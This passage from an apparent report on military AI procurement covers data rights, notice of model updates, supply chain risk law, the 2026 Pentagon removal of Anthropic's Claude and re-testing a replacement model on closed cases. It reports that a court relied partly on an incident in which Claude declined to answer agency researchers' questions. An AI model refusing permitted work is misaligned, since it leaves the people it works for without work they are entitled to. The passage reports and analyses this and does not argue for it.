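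For an analyst, rights to data often matter more than rights to code. A unit that owns its labelled snow images, closed cases and error log in a usable format can give them to the next supplier. If those records exist only inside the contractor's product, the unit has to start again. The Marine Corps message cited earlier describes Maven's data and interfaces as Defense Department property, which should make it easier to connect other software. To fine-tune a model, the unit also needs the weights or a tuning service from the supplier, and the resulting adjustments generally won't work with another company's model.

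The contract should also give the government the supplier's test results for each version, and the right to run its own tests. Directive 505's requirements for documentation and audits help, but they don't guarantee that the analyst sees the result for winter imagery. Notice of updates is just as important, because if a supplier replaces a model without telling anyone, the unit may spend weeks adding the new version's outcomes to the old version's log, and the error rate it calculates won't be accurate for either version. A sensible term would require several weeks' notice, a list of known changes and continued access to the old version until local tests are complete.

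Palantir, which supplies Maven's platform, says its software can work with many companies' language models. But a choice of models doesn't give the government an alternative to the platform, which is becoming harder to replace. It has taken over the work of several older systems, and in March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

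Procurement law can also force out a product that works well. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows agencies to exclude a supplier as a security risk, and two standard contract clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, pass such orders on to contractors. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a guide by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, contractors may have to identify and report any direct or indirect use of the excluded products in government work, and stop using them there if the department directs them to. Contractors can do this only if they know which models their own suppliers' products contain.

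### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

The Pentagon used this law against Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2026. According to a court ruling quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, and the Pentagon had also used Claude Gov, a version with different safeguards, since March 2025.

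The dispute began over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, because it did not consider current models reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it regarded this as a violation of fundamental rights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that law and policy already barred such uses and that people had to trust the military to some extent, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

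On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March under two laws. The government's underlying argument is that commanders can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to an operation. AFPI, a policy group that supported the government in court, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic called the designation unprecedented and unlawful, and argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the risks of AI.

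The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude declined to answer questions from researchers at an agency. In the other, Anthropic said that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

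Before the hearing, the D.C. Circuit appeals court asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. The government dropped its claim that the company could alter Claude Gov once it was in use, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of any company that trains and updates a model for the Pentagon, so this part of the reasoning is not specific to Anthropic. The refusals are more specific, although Anthropic had later resolved them. Refusals are also easier to measure than most faults, because a unit can put 100 past questions to any supplier's model and count how many it declines.

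Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Hegseth had set a six-month limit, which expired in late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work was complete and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September for analysis and for operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The same report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, quotes an official saying on 5 October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

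Both accounts of Maven could be partly true, for instance if the main service had changed models while some user-built assistants still ran on Claude. Either way, analysts that summer may not have known which model generated a summary. The software should record the model and version with every answer.

The case is not over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In an interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces in part, Michael said that Anthropic was still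 a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also described limits wider than Anthropic's two exceptions, including bans on battlefield management and weapons development.

### What a new model does to earlier tests

Michael concludes from the dispute that the Pentagon should never have depended on a single model, a lesson people on either side could accept. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for classified systems. Michael also reports that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. This is useful information about convenience, but users' preferences are a poor measure of accuracy, and he gives no error rates.

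Software that accepts any model will still run after a change of model, but its answers may differ. Lauren Kahn, who led the study of West Point cadets, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed that such models are "not just plug and play". Users had built assistants and functions on Claude, and had written and tested all the instructions for them with it. Another model may respond differently to the same instruction, leave out a field that the next program expects, or use "likely" to mean something else.

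Suppose a unit's old model got 80 of 100 closed cases right, and its new model gets 84 of the same cases right. The new model corrects 13 of the old model's 20 failures but fails on 9 cases that the old model got right. A split of 13 to 9 could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that the new model is better. It does show that 22 answers changed between right and wrong. An analyst who had learned that the tool was weak on dates and strong on place names may now be wrong about both.

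Her corrections for the old model can mislead her too. If its claims of 90% confidence were right 75% of the time, she learned to write "likely" when she saw 90%. If the new model's 90% claims are right 90% of the time, she would now understate the evidence by writing "likely", and should write "very likely" instead. The unit should keep the old log for judging reports written with the old model and start a new log for the new one.

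The unit can reuse the 100 closed cases to test a replacement model, provided that it owns them and has kept them out of both suppliers' training data. If two or three models were approved, the unit could run the cases on all of them every few months. If a court, a supplier or a minister then removed one at short notice, the analysts would already know how often the replacement was wrong.
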